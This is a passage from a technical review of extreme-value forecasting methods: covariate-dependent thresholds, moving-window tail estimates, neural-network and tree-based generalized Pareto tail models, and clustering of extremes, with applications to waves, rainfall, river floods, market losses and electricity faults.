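Filtering uses only the past of the series itself. Where the forecaster knows something else that matters, such as the month, the location or the weather, the threshold can depend on it directly. Northrop and Jonathan (2011), in *Threshold modelling of spatially-dependent non-stationary extremes*, set u(x) by quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share τ0 of the observations fall below. The regression minimises

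τ0 · (sum of distances above the curve) + (1 − τ0) · (sum of distances below it).

At τ0 = 0.95, the loss weights distance above the curve 19 times as heavily as distance below it, so about 5% of the points lie above the fitted curve. With no predictors, the result is the ordinary sample quantile.

Two arguments favor varying the threshold with a predictor to keep the exceedance rate constant. First, a threshold high enough for the GPD to fit at one value of the predictor may be too low at another. Second, estimating the predictor's effect precisely requires exceedances across its whole range, and a constant threshold tends to narrow the range where they occur.

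The curve for u(x) has to match the model for the tail. Suppose that the yearly maxima at x have location m(x), spread b(x) and a constant shape ξ, and that there are λ observations a year. The chance that one observation passes u is then approximately

(1/λ)[1 + ξ(u − m(x))/b(x)]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to p = 1 − τ0 and solving for u gives

u(x) = m(x) + c·b(x), with c = [(λp)^(−ξ) − 1]/ξ.

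The GPD scale at that threshold is σ(x) = b(x) + ξ(u(x) − m(x)), which simplifies to (λp)^(−ξ)b(x). If the spread b is constant, σ is constant and only the threshold varies. If m and b are linear in x, so is u. Forecasters often model the logarithm of b instead, to keep b positive, and a linear quantile regression is then inconsistent with the tail model.

Northrop and Jonathan applied this to peak wave heights that a physical model reconstructed for 315 hurricanes between 1900 and 2005 at 72 sites in the Gulf of Mexico. Their threshold is a quadratic function of longitude and latitude with τ0 = 0.6, which is low, but the data are already storm peaks. The threshold ranges from 2.85 to 3.48 metres and leaves between 123 and 130 exceedances at every site. Letting ξ vary with location did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.30), so they kept it constant.

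Their estimate of ξ was 0.066, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to 0.223. An earlier analysis of the same data with a constant threshold of 2.5 metres gave −0.098, which implies an upper limit on wave height. The change of sign cannot be attributed to the moving threshold alone, because that threshold is also higher than 2.5 metres everywhere and the earlier model ignored differences between sites.

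As a check, they counted the observations above the estimated 105-year levels. The record covers 105 years, so they expected about 72, one per site, and found 113. They do not consider this excessive because one great hurricane raises the waves at many neighbouring sites at once. For the same reason, the check has little power to detect a bad model.

Ben Youngman extended the approach in 2019 by letting the threshold and the GPD parameters follow flexible curves, and wrote the software package evgam for it. Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026) used it in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* on simulated rain from four climate-model runs, each with 165 years of daily values at 25 locations. They set u at each month's 95% quantile, let σ vary by month, and kept the shape constant in two of their three analyses. They used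 12 separate monthly thresholds because smooth yearly curves flattened the seasons too much and left a seasonal pattern in the residuals. Adding temperature or a trend over the years did not improve the fit significantly.

A varying threshold does not always estimate the tail better than a constant one. In *Constant versus Covariate Dependent Threshold in the Peaks-Over Threshold Method*, Minkah and de Wet (2018) simulated data in which ξ falls as a predictor x rises from 0 to 1, drawing 1,000 samples at each of three sizes (1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 values). They compared a constant threshold with thresholds set by quantile regression and by expectile regression, which minimises weighted squared distances rather than weighted absolute ones.

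| Predictor x | True ξ | Most accurate threshold for ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.50 | Constant |
| 0.57 | 0.30 | Constant |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | Usually expectile |

For the same total number of exceedances, a constant threshold has more of them where values are large, which probably explains its accuracy there. At x = 0.99 few observations exceed it, and it does badly. The simulation is unusual because the shape parameter ξ changes by a factor of four between the first and last of these points. It also measures the error in ξ, not in the alarm level.

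Another approach estimates the moving threshold together with the rest of the distribution. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates crash risk from near-misses at three intersections with traffic lights in Surrey, British Columbia, using a spliced model whose threshold can change with each cycle of the lights. Of the five distributions tried for the body of the data, the lognormal worked best. Its crash estimates were more accurate than those from threshold plots or from quantile regression at the 85% level, which was chosen from levels between 80% and 95%. Three intersections are too few to show that the approach is better in general, and the estimated threshold depends on the choice of body, as it did with the Padova rain.

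### Estimating the tail in a moving window

A forecaster who has no useful predictors can still fit the tail to the data around each date. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, do this with a weighted version of Hill's estimator. For each date, they take all observations within a window and give each a weight that falls smoothly to zero at the window's edges. The weighted quantile at a high level becomes the threshold u for the whole window, and the local shape is

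ξ = (weighted sum of ln(X/u) over the exceedances) / (weighted number of exceedances).

Weissman's formula, with the local u and ξ, then gives the alarm level.

They apply one threshold to the whole window because an alternative with a separate threshold for each date produced false changes in shape. In their simulation, 9,000 Pareto values had a constant ξ of 0.25 but a scale that doubled for a tenth of the period. The alternative's estimate dropped to 0.15 around the jump, whereas theirs stayed within 0.03 of the true value. However, the alternative also divides by the expected number of exceedances instead of the actual number. For exact Pareto data, ln(X/u) has mean ξ above any threshold u, so separate thresholds alone cannot cause the error. The result is therefore not evidence against quantile-regression thresholds as such.

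Li and Peng studied daily losses on the S&P 500 from January 1990 to June 2026. A simple rolling Hill estimate of the tail shape, from the 50 largest losses in each 500-day window, ranged from 0.24 to 0.78. Their own estimate stayed between 0.22 and 0.42, and a test did not reject a constant shape (p = 0.22). After they filtered the returns with a GARCH model, the estimated shape ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 and the test rejected a constant shape (p = 0.019). This second result is fragile. It used gains and losses together, and it disappeared when they halved the number of exceedances (p = 0.42).

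They also forecast the 99% quantile of the next day's loss for 6,656 days from 2000 onwards, using only earlier data. The static forecast kept its value from the 1990s data. The other two updated the threshold daily, one with ξ fixed at its 1990s value of 0.329 and one with ξ updated as well. A well-calibrated forecast would have about 67 violations, which are days when the loss exceeds the forecast.

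| Forecast | Violations | Rate in 2008–09 | Rate in the 2020 crash | Most in any 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 123 | 10.7% | 50.0% | 37 |
| Updated threshold, fixed shape | 78 | 3.9% | 41.7% | 14 |
| Updated threshold and shape | 87 | 4.8% | 37.5% | 15 |

Updating the threshold brought most of the improvement. Updating the shape made the total slightly worse here, but with estimates from the last 2,500 days instead of the whole past, updating the shape cut the violations from 111 to 75. The percentages for 2020 are consistent with an episode of 24 trading days, so the three forecasts differ there by only one to three days.

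The static forecast is a weak baseline, since few risk managers would leave a model untouched for 26 years. In 2008–09 the updated forecasts still failed about four or five times as often as they should have. A window several years long cannot keep up with volatility that doubles within weeks. A GARCH filter is designed to follow such changes, but the study does not include a filtered forecast for comparison. It also extrapolates very little, from a threshold exceeded on about 2% to 8% of days to a level exceeded on 1%, so it tests the moving threshold much more than the tail model.

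### What the flexibility costs

Quantile regression replaces the choice of u with the choice of τ0, which was 60%, 85% and 95% in the examples above. Northrop and Jonathan chose theirs from a stability plot, which is subjective. Using a single τ0 also assumes that the GPD becomes accurate at the same quantile under all conditions. *Modelling non-stationary extremes of storm severity* (2020) sets the threshold from local estimates of the shape parameter instead of using a constant exceedance rate, which it presents as the obvious choice.

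A threshold with more parameters takes more data to estimate. With a 95% threshold, 165 years of daily rain leave about 250 exceedances for each calendar month, before allowing for wet spells that last several days. Ten years leave 15. For an exponential tail and independent days, the standard error of a monthly threshold is about a quarter of σ with ten years of data and 6% of σ with 165 years. An error in the threshold shifts the alarm level by the same amount, so a ten-year threshold that is one standard error too low raises the month's false-alarm rate by 28%. Smoothing across the months would reduce the scatter but would introduce the bias that Healy and colleagues found in their yearly curves.

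Most analyses treat the fitted threshold as known. Li and Peng calculated that allowing for its error raises the standard error of the logarithm of their 99% forecast by 11% to 62%. The increase is largest when the forecast lies close to the threshold, because error in the shape parameter ξ then contributes less to the standard error.

Fitting within a window tracks change over time but makes the estimate less certain. In the S&P study, the window extends 918 trading days to either side of each date, and the weighting leaves the equivalent of about 20 to 35 exceedances. Allowing for the clustering of losses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06 at ξ = 0.3. One standard error changes the forecast by only 5% at the 99% level, but at q = 0.0001 it multiplies the alarm level by 1.4 or 0.7. One fit to all 36 years with the same share of exceedances would cut the error in the alarm level to about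 15%, but it would not capture any change over time. A forecaster has only the past half of the window, so the local estimate is even less certain.

Narrowing the window to follow faster changes leaves fewer exceedances. The usual remedy is to lower the threshold, which reintroduces the bias that a low threshold causes. Li and Peng simulated 1,000 Student-t values with a slowly rising ξ and took the top 10% as the tail. The average bias in the estimated ξ was 0.073, larger than the standard deviation of 0.062. With exact Pareto data, the bias was only 0.008. They recommend repeating the analysis with several windows and thresholds.

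### Getting one return level from many thresholds

A dike needs one height, and a moving threshold gives a different level for each condition. For the wave heights this causes no difficulty, because an oil platform stays at its site and each site has its own return level. When the conditions change over time, the forecaster can average the conditional probabilities. For a level z above all the thresholds,

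P(X > z) = the average over x of (1 − τ0)[1 + ξ(z − u(x))/σ(x)]^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to q and solving for z gives the marginal level. In the two-season example, the separate fits again give 17.0. Averaging the two seasonal levels of 9.2 and 18.4 would give 13.8, which is far too low. Healy and colleagues average over the months by simulation, drawing many artificial years from their monthly fits and counting how often the rain exceeds the level of interest.

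Averaging can also change the shape of the tail. In the S&P study, ξ was about 0.30 for the raw losses and 0.21 for the filtered losses. The highest losses come disproportionately from the most volatile days, so the marginal tail is heavier than the tail on any given day. A forecaster therefore cannot use the shape estimated from the filtered losses to forecast a 100-year loss.

A referee told McNeil and Frey that conditional forecasts would make banks' capital requirements swing wildly. They replied that a bank can adjust its exposure even if it cannot quickly raise capital, and that managers should know when the risk has changed. They also argued that setting capital rules is an economic problem, separate from estimating risk. For longer-term questions, such as the loss to expect once in five years, they recommend also using the marginal forecast.

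A lasting trend is harder to handle because there is no fixed mix of conditions to average over. The 100-year level in a warming climate depends on which hundred years are chosen and on how the warming continues. Meurer, Buschow and colleagues (2026), in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe*, object that a moving quantile threshold only shifts the change into the threshold. They keep the threshold fixed and let the probability of passing it vary, which suits their question of whether greenhouse gases have made European heatwaves more likely. Beyond a general shift towards higher temperatures, they found no reliable change in the shape of the extremes. A health service that plans for days above 35 °C also needs a fixed threshold, but an engineer watching for a faulty temperature sensor needs one that follows the season.

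## Tail quantiles learned by forecasting models

A simple regression is enough for a threshold that depends on the month or the location. But a flood office may have ten days of rainfall from six gauges, and an electricity company may have a full weather forecast for every district. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can handle that many inputs and the interactions between them. They can also estimate quantiles, but only up to a certain level.

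### Training on the rare quantile itself

The direct approach trains a model at the level the user wants, such as τ = 0.9999. Its loss is the pinball loss, the weighted distance that quantile regression minimises. For a forecast q and an outcome y,

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

With enough data, the average loss is smallest when q is the true quantile. But suppose that only one of n training values lies above q. Raising q by a small amount δ reduces the loss on that value by τδ and increases the loss on each of the others by (1 − τ)δ. The increase pays off whenever

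τ > (n − 1)(1 − τ), or equivalently n(1 − τ) < 1.

The left side of the second inequality is the number of training values expected above the quantile. For any τ that makes this number less than one, the best q is the largest value in the sample. With 1,000 values, models trained for the 1-in-2,000 and 1-in-a-million levels therefore produce the same estimate.

Predictors make tail quantiles harder to estimate, because only some of the training data resemble the current conditions. A forest that bases its forecast on 100 similar cases cannot predict a value above the largest of them, so it has little information beyond about the 99% quantile. *Extremal Random Forests* (Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke, 2022) shows this problem in wage data from the 1980 US census, where the high-quantile curves from an ordinary quantile forest followed individual top earners in the training data.

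The pinball loss also fails as a test of the finished model. If no test value exceeds its forecast, each value's loss is (1 − τ) times its distance below the forecast, so slightly lower forecasts always score better. With 1,000 test values and τ = 0.9999, no value exceeds its forecast about 90% of the time, even when the forecasts are exactly right.

### Two models and a formula

The usual remedy splits the work between two models:

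1. Train a quantile regression at a moderate level τ0, often 80%, to get the threshold u(x).
2. Compute the excess z = y − u(x) for each training value above its threshold.
3. Train a second model on the excesses to predict σ(x) and ξ(x). Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the GPD, which machine-learning papers call the deviance.
4. Put u(x), σ(x) and ξ(x) into the conditional formula for the alarm level.

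A sample of 2,000 observations has, on average, one above the 99.95% quantile and 400 above the 80% quantile, and the deviance uses all 400. The deviance can also be used to compare settings on held-out data at levels where the pinball loss cannot.

As with SPOT on a forecaster's errors, the threshold for each value in step 2 should come from a model that did not train on that value. Otherwise the excesses are too small. In a random forest, each tree trains on a subsample, so the forest can compute each value's threshold using only the trees that left it out. Other models need separate fits that each omit part of the data.

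### A neural network with a GPD output

Pasche and Engelke use a neural network for step 3 and call it EQRN, for extreme quantile regression network. In the time-series version, both models are recurrent networks, which process the recent past one day at a time and carry a summary forward.

The second network predicts ξ and ν = σ(1 + ξ) instead of ξ and σ. The covariance matrix given earlier for GPD fits shows why. Errors in σ and ξ are negatively correlated, so a training step that changes one of them also disturbs the other. For ν the correlation vanishes:

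Cov(ν, ξ) = (1 + ξ)Cov(σ, ξ) + σVar(ξ) = [−σ(1 + ξ)² + σ(1 + ξ)²]/N_u = 0.

In terms of ν, the loss for an excess z is

(1 + 1/ξ) ln(1 + ξ(1 + ξ)z/ν) + ln ν − ln(1 + ξ).

This substitution made training more stable in every setting that Pasche and Engelke tried. They also keep ν positive and can restrict ξ to values between −0.5 and 0.7, which prevents implausible values early in training. The forecaster can use a single ξ for all conditions.

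The second network also takes the threshold u(x) and its values on previous days as inputs. This consistently improved accuracy, and it also helped the competing methods. An improvement is expected in the main simulation, where each observation is the absolute value of a Gaussian variable multiplied by a volatility that depends on the past five days of the series and of one predictor. The conditional distributions therefore differ only in scale, so the right σ(x) is a fixed multiple of u(x). This proportionality doesn't hold for a river whose normal flow is far from zero, so the gain may be smaller there.

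The simulated series had 7,000 values, 2,000 of them used for validation. All the methods that modelled the tail with a conditional GPD used the same 80% thresholds, so they were equally accurate at that level. At higher levels their errors diverged, and EQRN's were the smallest. A model that varied the threshold but kept σ and ξ constant did poorly because the spread changes with the volatility.

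The network that performed best in validation had 128 units and a constant ξ. Its architecture implies roughly 68,000 weights, but it was trained on only about 1,000 excesses. Early stopping and a penalty on large weights kept it from memorising the excesses. The penalty made the forecasts less variable but biased the highest ones.

A second set of simulations used independent data with ten predictors and a varying ξ. EQRN again had the smallest errors, and its lead grew with the quantile level. Every method that used a GPD took the true 80% quantile as its threshold, so the results leave out the errors of the first model, which would normally estimate that threshold.

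### The Aare forecast

For the river Aare, Pasche and Engelke trained both networks on daily data from 1930 to 1958 and never refitted them. The inputs were the previous ten days of flow at Bern and an upstream station, and of rain at six weather stations. The GPD network had about 3,800 weights and was trained on roughly 1,550 excesses.

This model produced the forecast described earlier, a 2.5% chance the day before the river passed its static 100-year level in August 2005. Similarly heavy rain three weeks earlier, on 2 August, had not raised the forecast much, and the river stayed below that level.

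The test period ran to 2014 and contained four episodes above that level. Pasche and Engelke tried a rule that issues a warning when the probability reaches 100 times the static one, or about 0.27%. It gave a warning before all four episodes, but it averaged 1.3 warnings a year, or about 74 over nearly 57 years, so roughly 70 were not followed by such a flood. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a warning only puts a crew on standby, but not if it closes a city centre.

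The network's quantiles were fairly well calibrated on the test period, with slightly more exceedances than expected. There are too few test days to check the conditional 100-year level used for the warnings, since a correct one would be exceeded only 0.6 times on average in the 20,697 days.

The Swiss authorities' forecasts underestimated the 2005 flood, partly because forecasters distrusted the extreme rainfall predictions. Pasche and Engelke could not compare their model directly with the official forecasts because the exact forecasts from that time are not available.

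### Boosted trees and random forests

Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, build the tail model from small decision trees. Their method, gbex, starts with one σ and one ξ for all the data. In each round, it takes a random subsample of the excesses and calculates how the deviance changes with σ and ξ. It fits one tree to the changes for σ and another to those for ξ, and adds a small fraction of each tree to the model. Because a few extreme values can make these steps very large, gbex caps the step in each leaf at 1.

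The extremal random forest of Gnecco and colleagues instead fits a separate GPD for each new x. A forest measures how similar each past case is to x by how often the two end up in the same leaf, and these similarities become weights w_i(x) in the likelihood. The method minimises

[1/(1 − τ0)] · Σ w_i(x) · deviance_i + λ(ξ − ξ0)²,

where the sum runs over the excesses and ξ0 is usually the shape fitted to all of them together. The last term pulls ξ(x) towards that common value.

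| | EQRN | gbex | Extremal random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of σ(x) and ξ(x) | Two outputs of one network | Two separate sums of trees | One weighted fit for each x |
| Way to keep ξ constant | One trainable number for ξ | Trees for ξ with no splits | Very large λ |
| Limits on overfitting | Weight penalty, early stopping, bounds on ξ | Number and depth of trees, slower learning for ξ, minimum leaf size | Minimum leaf size, penalty λ |

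The penalty in the forest is weaker than it looks. The sum in the formula is an average deviance per excess, and its curvature in ξ is about 1/(1 + ξ)² when σ is refitted for each ξ. For ξ near 0.23, the value λ = 0.01 that Gnecco and colleagues used for the wages therefore moves the estimate only about 3% of the way to ξ0. Most of the smoothing probably comes from the minimum leaf size, which Gnecco and colleagues call the most important setting because large leaves spread the weights over more cases.

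Both tree methods cope well with irrelevant inputs. In a simulation with 2,000 values and 40 predictors, of which only one mattered, gbex was about as accurate as an additive model with four predictors. In a similar test with ten predictors, gbex and the extremal forest were by far the most accurate methods. Gnecco and colleagues claim only that their forest is competitive with boosting and easier to tune. They prove that its estimates converge to the true parameters as the sample grows, but the proof assumes a heavy tail, a known threshold and excesses that follow a GPD exactly.

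EQRN outperformed gbex in Pasche and Engelke's comparisons, including a design taken from the gbex paper. For the Aare river, however, gbex was the only competing method whose forecasts were neither too sluggish nor too erratic.

Velthoen and colleagues applied gbex to nearly nine years of daily rain at seven Dutch stations, using a weather model's forecasts from the day before as predictors. At six of the seven stations, the day of the year had the most influence on ξ, with heavier tails in summer and autumn. Each station has about 650 excesses, so a season has about 160, which gives its ξ a standard error of about 0.09. The agreement between stations makes the pattern more credible, although neighbouring stations share many storms.

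They also compared the 99.95% forecasts with the wettest day at each of three stations, when 50 to 67 millimetres fell. The forecasts were close to 75 millimetres, the Dutch threshold for an orange warning. But the model appears to have been fitted to the full record, including those days, so the comparison illustrates the method but doesn't test it on unseen data.

### Electricity faults and peak demand

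Counts need a different tail model, because a GPD is continuous and a network cannot have 12.4 faults. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, use a discrete GPD. If G is the distribution function of the GPD, the probability that a count passes the threshold by exactly k is G(k + 1) − G(k). (The paper labels this difference a cumulative probability, which would be G(k + 1).)

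Their system forecasts daily faults in the districts of Scottish Power Energy Networks up to four days ahead. Additive quantile regressions on wind speed and other weather variables describe the distribution up to a transition level between 75% and 95%, and the discrete GPD describes the tail above it. The GPD's scale can vary with the weather, but its shape ξ stays constant within each district because estimating a varying shape would require many more exceedances.

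Their simulations also measure how badly the direct approach fails. The table shows the typical error in the quantile when the tail does not depend on the weather.

| Level | True quantile, ξ = 0 | Quantile regression alone | With GPD tail | True quantile, ξ = 0.3 | Quantile regression alone | With GPD tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
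| 0.999 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 38.8 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.9999 | 30.1 | 60.1 | 3.9 | 73.3 | 40.3 | 12.0 |

Quantile regression alone and the GPD method barely differ at the 95% quantile. At the 99.99% quantile with ξ = 0, the error of quantile regression alone is twice the quantile. The comparison favours the GPD, however, because the simulated tail follows a discrete GPD exactly and the method starts the tail at the correct level.

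Maia and colleagues judged the forecasts of real faults by the probabilities of green, amber and red days, where red days have the most faults. The GPD tail improved most of these probabilities, but the red-day probabilities got worse in a few districts with very few red days. Engineers who used the forecasts from October 2024 reported better preparation for storms and shorter power cuts, but the trial had no comparison group.

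Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, avoid a threshold by forecasting the day's maximum electricity demand. They fit the extreme-value distribution for block maxima with an ensemble of trees, and let all three parameters, including the shape, depend on the weather and the calendar. In their case study, the method reduced the generating capacity committed over the year by 38% compared with industry practice, at the same risk requirement. The method still requires choosing a block length, and a day is a short block because it has only 24 hourly values, each closely related to the one before, whereas the theory concerns the maximum of many.

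### General-purpose forecasters

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many different series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. Most published tests of them do not reach the quantiles that matter for rare spikes. *Chronos-2* (2025) reported that its model was the best calibrated in 23 of 24 comparisons, but the widest interval ran from the 1% to the 99% quantile. An alarm with q = 0.0001 is a hundred times rarer than a value above that 99% quantile. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested tail calibration only at the 10% and 90% quantiles, where models that were generally overconfident became more so. It left the 99.9% quantile to future work.

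Tests on extreme events have given mixed results. In *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which covers fine-particle pollution from California wildfires, no foundation model matched the two recurrent networks trained for the task. Chronos-2 came close six hours ahead, with an average error of 4.84 against 4.53 for one of those networks. But it was the only model whose root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, became unstable and grew with the forecast horizon. In *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026), many comparisons of foundation models on critical tail events ended in draws. The score is designed to produce a tie when the test data contain no such event.

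Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested whether 12 foundation models could predict which future periods of a mostly empty series would contain any activity. The models' point forecasts ranked the periods little better than simple seasonal averages did. One reason is that many models report the median, which is zero whenever the chance of activity is below 50%, so a period with a 1% chance looks the same as one with a 49% chance. Simple classifiers trained on the internal features of six of the models did better than the models' own forecasts in 29 of 30 cases, so the features contain information about rare events that the standard output discards. The study covered whether an event occurs but not how large it is.

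A foundation model could still supply the first stage. Its 90% or 95% quantile would serve as the threshold u(x), and the forecaster would fit a GPD to the excesses in their own series. The model would then only need to be accurate at a quantile level where its accuracy can be tested.

### The threshold that remains

A forecaster using a learned model still has to choose τ0. The main experiments with EQRN, gbex and the extremal forest all used 80%, which is low compared with the levels in earlier sections. Pasche and Engelke found that 80% was the most accurate level in their simulation, though accuracy differed little between neighbouring levels. They explain that a model with many predictors needs more data, which favours a low threshold, and suggest that a flexible network can compensate for some of the bias this introduces.

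The first part of this explanation is sound. The second is limited because, although a network can give each x its own σ and ξ, the modeled tail at any one x is still a GPD. If the true excesses at that x do not follow a GPD, no choice of σ(x) and ξ(x) will fit them.

The simulation could hardly have revealed this, because it tested τ0 only for quantiles up to 99.95%. The absolute value of a Gaussian variable has the same tail above its 80% quantile as the Gaussian itself has above its 90% quantile. The earlier moment-matched fit for that tail puts the 99.95% level only 3% too low, an error that the network's other errors could easily hide. It puts the one-in-a-million level 14% too low, so values would exceed it 27 times as often as intended.

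Forecasters cannot use the usual validation loss to choose τ0 either. As Pasche and Engelke point out, each level produces a different set of excesses, so the losses are not comparable. Maia and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each candidate's probabilities of green, amber and red days on the same held-out years. Forecasters could also compare the fitted tails above one common, higher threshold v(x), as Northrop and colleagues did with constant thresholds.

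Even then, with τ0 at 80%, 95% of the excesses lie below the 99% quantile, so the deviance depends mainly on the fit at these moderate levels.

The shape ξ is the other weak point. In the simulation with 2,000 values, the true ξ was 0.25 and there were 400 excesses. One ξ fitted to all of them has a standard error of about 0.06. If the model in effect estimates ξ separately in four regions, each with 100 excesses, the standard error doubles to 0.125. The true 99.95% level is 13.9σ above the threshold. If ξ is off by one standard error in either direction, the estimated distance ranges from 11.7σ to 16.8σ with the pooled shape and from 9.9σ to 20.5σ with the regional ones. These ranges are for a fixed ν, since its errors are uncorrelated with those of ξ.

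These methods therefore restrict ξ much more than σ. In gbex, the learning rate for ξ was 7 to 15 times lower than for σ, and cross-validation can choose to keep ξ constant. Where the true shape was constant, letting both parameters vary in more complex ways increased the error. On the US wages, the extremal forest's estimates of ξ ranged only from 0.22 to 0.24 across years of education. A single ξ fitted to the same 650 or so excesses would have a standard error of about 0.05, so this range is no evidence that the shape varied. But the scale jumped at around 15 to 16 years of education, and a model with one scale for everyone did worse at high levels. With a few hundred excesses, it makes sense to start with a constant ξ and a flexible σ(x), and to let ξ vary only if that lowers the deviance on held-out data.

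## Clustered spikes and checking whether a forecast is right

Comparing models on held-out data shows which one fits the excesses better, but not whether alarms come as often as q implies. Counting the alarms can test this, but the count is harder to interpret because real spikes tend to arrive in runs. One storm keeps a river high for days, and a market crash brings several bad days close together, so 50 exceedances of u may come from only 15 separate events.

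### Clusters and the extremal index

For a stationary series, exceedances of a high level form a compound Poisson process in the limit, according to *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008). Clusters arrive independently at random, and each contains a random number of exceedances. The extremal index θ measures this clustering. It is the reciprocal of the mean cluster size at very high thresholds and equals 1 for independent values. *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (2008), which applies the index to floods, interprets θ = 0.5 as extremes coming in pairs. A total of 50 exceedances in 15 clusters gives an estimate of θ = 15/50 = 0.3.

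The index also governs the largest value in a period:

P(largest of n values ≤ z) ≈ F(z)^(nθ),

where F(z) is the probability that one value is at most z. With θ = 0.3, the largest of 1,000 values behaves like the largest of 300 independent ones.

To estimate θ, a forecaster must decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. The runs method ends a cluster once r readings in a row lie at or below u. Take u = 10 and these 24 invented readings:

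7, 12, 15, 9, 11, 6, 5, 8, 4, 7, 13, 6, 9, 5, 3, 8, 17, 14, 12, 16, 9, 7, 6, 8.

Eight of them exceed 10, with a mean excess of 3.75. Dividing the number of clusters by eight estimates θ.

| r | Clusters | θ | Mean excess of the cluster peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 15), (11), (13), (17, 14, 12, 16) | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | (12, 15, 11), (13), (17, 14, 12, 16) | 0.38 | 5.0 |
| 6 | All eight together | 0.13 | 7.0 |

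The right r depends on how long one event lasts, which a hydrologist is more likely to know than someone monitoring a network. The blocks method cuts the series into blocks and counts those that contain an exceedance. Drees (2011), in *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index*, warns that the method's large bias makes its estimates very sensitive to the threshold. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015), a study of loads on structures, favors the runs method because its bias is usually smaller.

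In 2003, Ferro and Segers used the gaps between exceedances to estimate θ without choosing r. At a high threshold, a share 1 − θ of the gaps is close to zero compared with the rest, which are roughly exponential. They fitted this mixture to the gaps.

### What clustering does to the forecast

*Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) describes three ways to handle dependent exceedances. A forecaster can keep one value per cluster, keep every exceedance and widen the confidence intervals, or model the dependence and fit the tail distribution to the residuals, as McNeil and Frey did with their volatility filter.

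When a forecast uses only the cluster peaks, N_u in the formula for z_q must be the number of clusters, and z_q becomes a level exceeded by events rather than by individual readings. It is easy to combine the peaks' larger excesses with the full count of exceedances by mistake, which sets the alarm level too high.

The distinction matters most for return levels. Suppose the hand-worked tail (u = 10, σ = 2, ξ = 0.2, with 2% of readings above u) describes daily readings with θ = 0.2. On average, one reading per 100 years passes 37.4, but these readings come in clusters that average five, so an event reaches 37.4 only about once in 500 years. One event per century, on average, reaches 27.1. Treating the days as independent would therefore make a dike designed for the 100-year event about ten units too high.

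The effect of clustering on the marginal alarm level is less clear. In their 2026 review, Belzile and Davison simulated series with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values. The dependence had little effect on which thresholds most methods chose, but ignoring it led to large upward biases in high quantiles and return levels. The bias in return levels follows from the argument above, but the bias in quantiles is harder to explain. *Limitations of the Generalized Pareto Distribution-based estimators for the local dimension* (2024) points out that shuffling a series leaves its exceedances unchanged, and therefore the GPD fit. Accordingly, Bücher and Zhou need no extremal index to estimate marginal quantiles, and expect dependence to raise the variance. Greater variance causes some upward bias, because estimates of far levels scatter further above the truth than below it. But a correlation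 of 0.5 only about doubles the variance of the number of values above the 80% quantile, which seems too little for a large bias.

Clustering also makes the estimated exceedance rate less precise. If cluster sizes follow a geometric distribution, the variance of the number of exceedances is 2/θ − 1 times its value for independent readings. For θ = 0.3 the factor is 5.7, so 50 exceedances give about as precise an estimate as nine independent ones. At best, if every cluster had the same size, they would be equivalent to 15.

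### Intervals for dependent series

Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, keep all the exceedances and correct the uncertainty:

1. Compute the posterior for ξ and σ as if the excesses were independent.
2. Count the exceedances of several high levels in sliding blocks of, for example, 50 readings. The variances and covariances of these counts show how much the dependence inflates the errors.
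3. Stretch the posterior around the maximum-likelihood estimate until its spread matches the inflated errors.
4. Convert it into a posterior for the alarm level, and stretch that again to allow for the error in the threshold.

They tested the method on 5,000 simulated series of 2,000 values, using the 100 largest values in each series. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the level that one value in 2,000 exceeds. In the last two rows, the level is conditional and the GPD describes the residuals of a time-series model.

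| Series | Posterior without correction | Corrected posterior | Maximum likelihood with corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, ξ = 1 | 45% | 88% | 59% |
| Autoregressive with moving-average term, ξ = 0.5 | 55% | 92% | 69% |
| Volatility clusters (ARCH), ξ ≈ 0.49 | 78% | 95% | 79% |
| Conditional level, independent residuals | 94% | 92% | 89% |
| Conditional level, residuals with volatility clusters | 86% | 95% | 85% |

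In the first series, each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a heavy-tailed shock. In theory, θ is 0.2 and the variance factor is 9, so an uncorrected interval for ξ is a third as wide as it should be. Such an interval would contain the true shape 49% of the time, and in the simulation it did so 52% of the time. The correction does little harm when the residuals are independent. It also does better than the maximum-likelihood interval, which is symmetric around the estimate even though the errors in estimating a far level are not.

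### Modelling when the next spike will come

Runs also carry information, since a spike today makes another tomorrow more likely. Ross and Markwick (2026), in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process*, model the times of exceedances as a self-exciting process. The rate of exceedances at time t is

λ(t) = μ + κ · [sum of h(t − t_i) over past exceedances t_i],

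where μ is a background rate, κ is the average number of further exceedances that each one triggers directly, and h describes how the effect fades. They learn the form of h from the data. The GPD scale varies from cluster to cluster, while all clusters share one ξ, because many have too few exceedances for a shape of their own.

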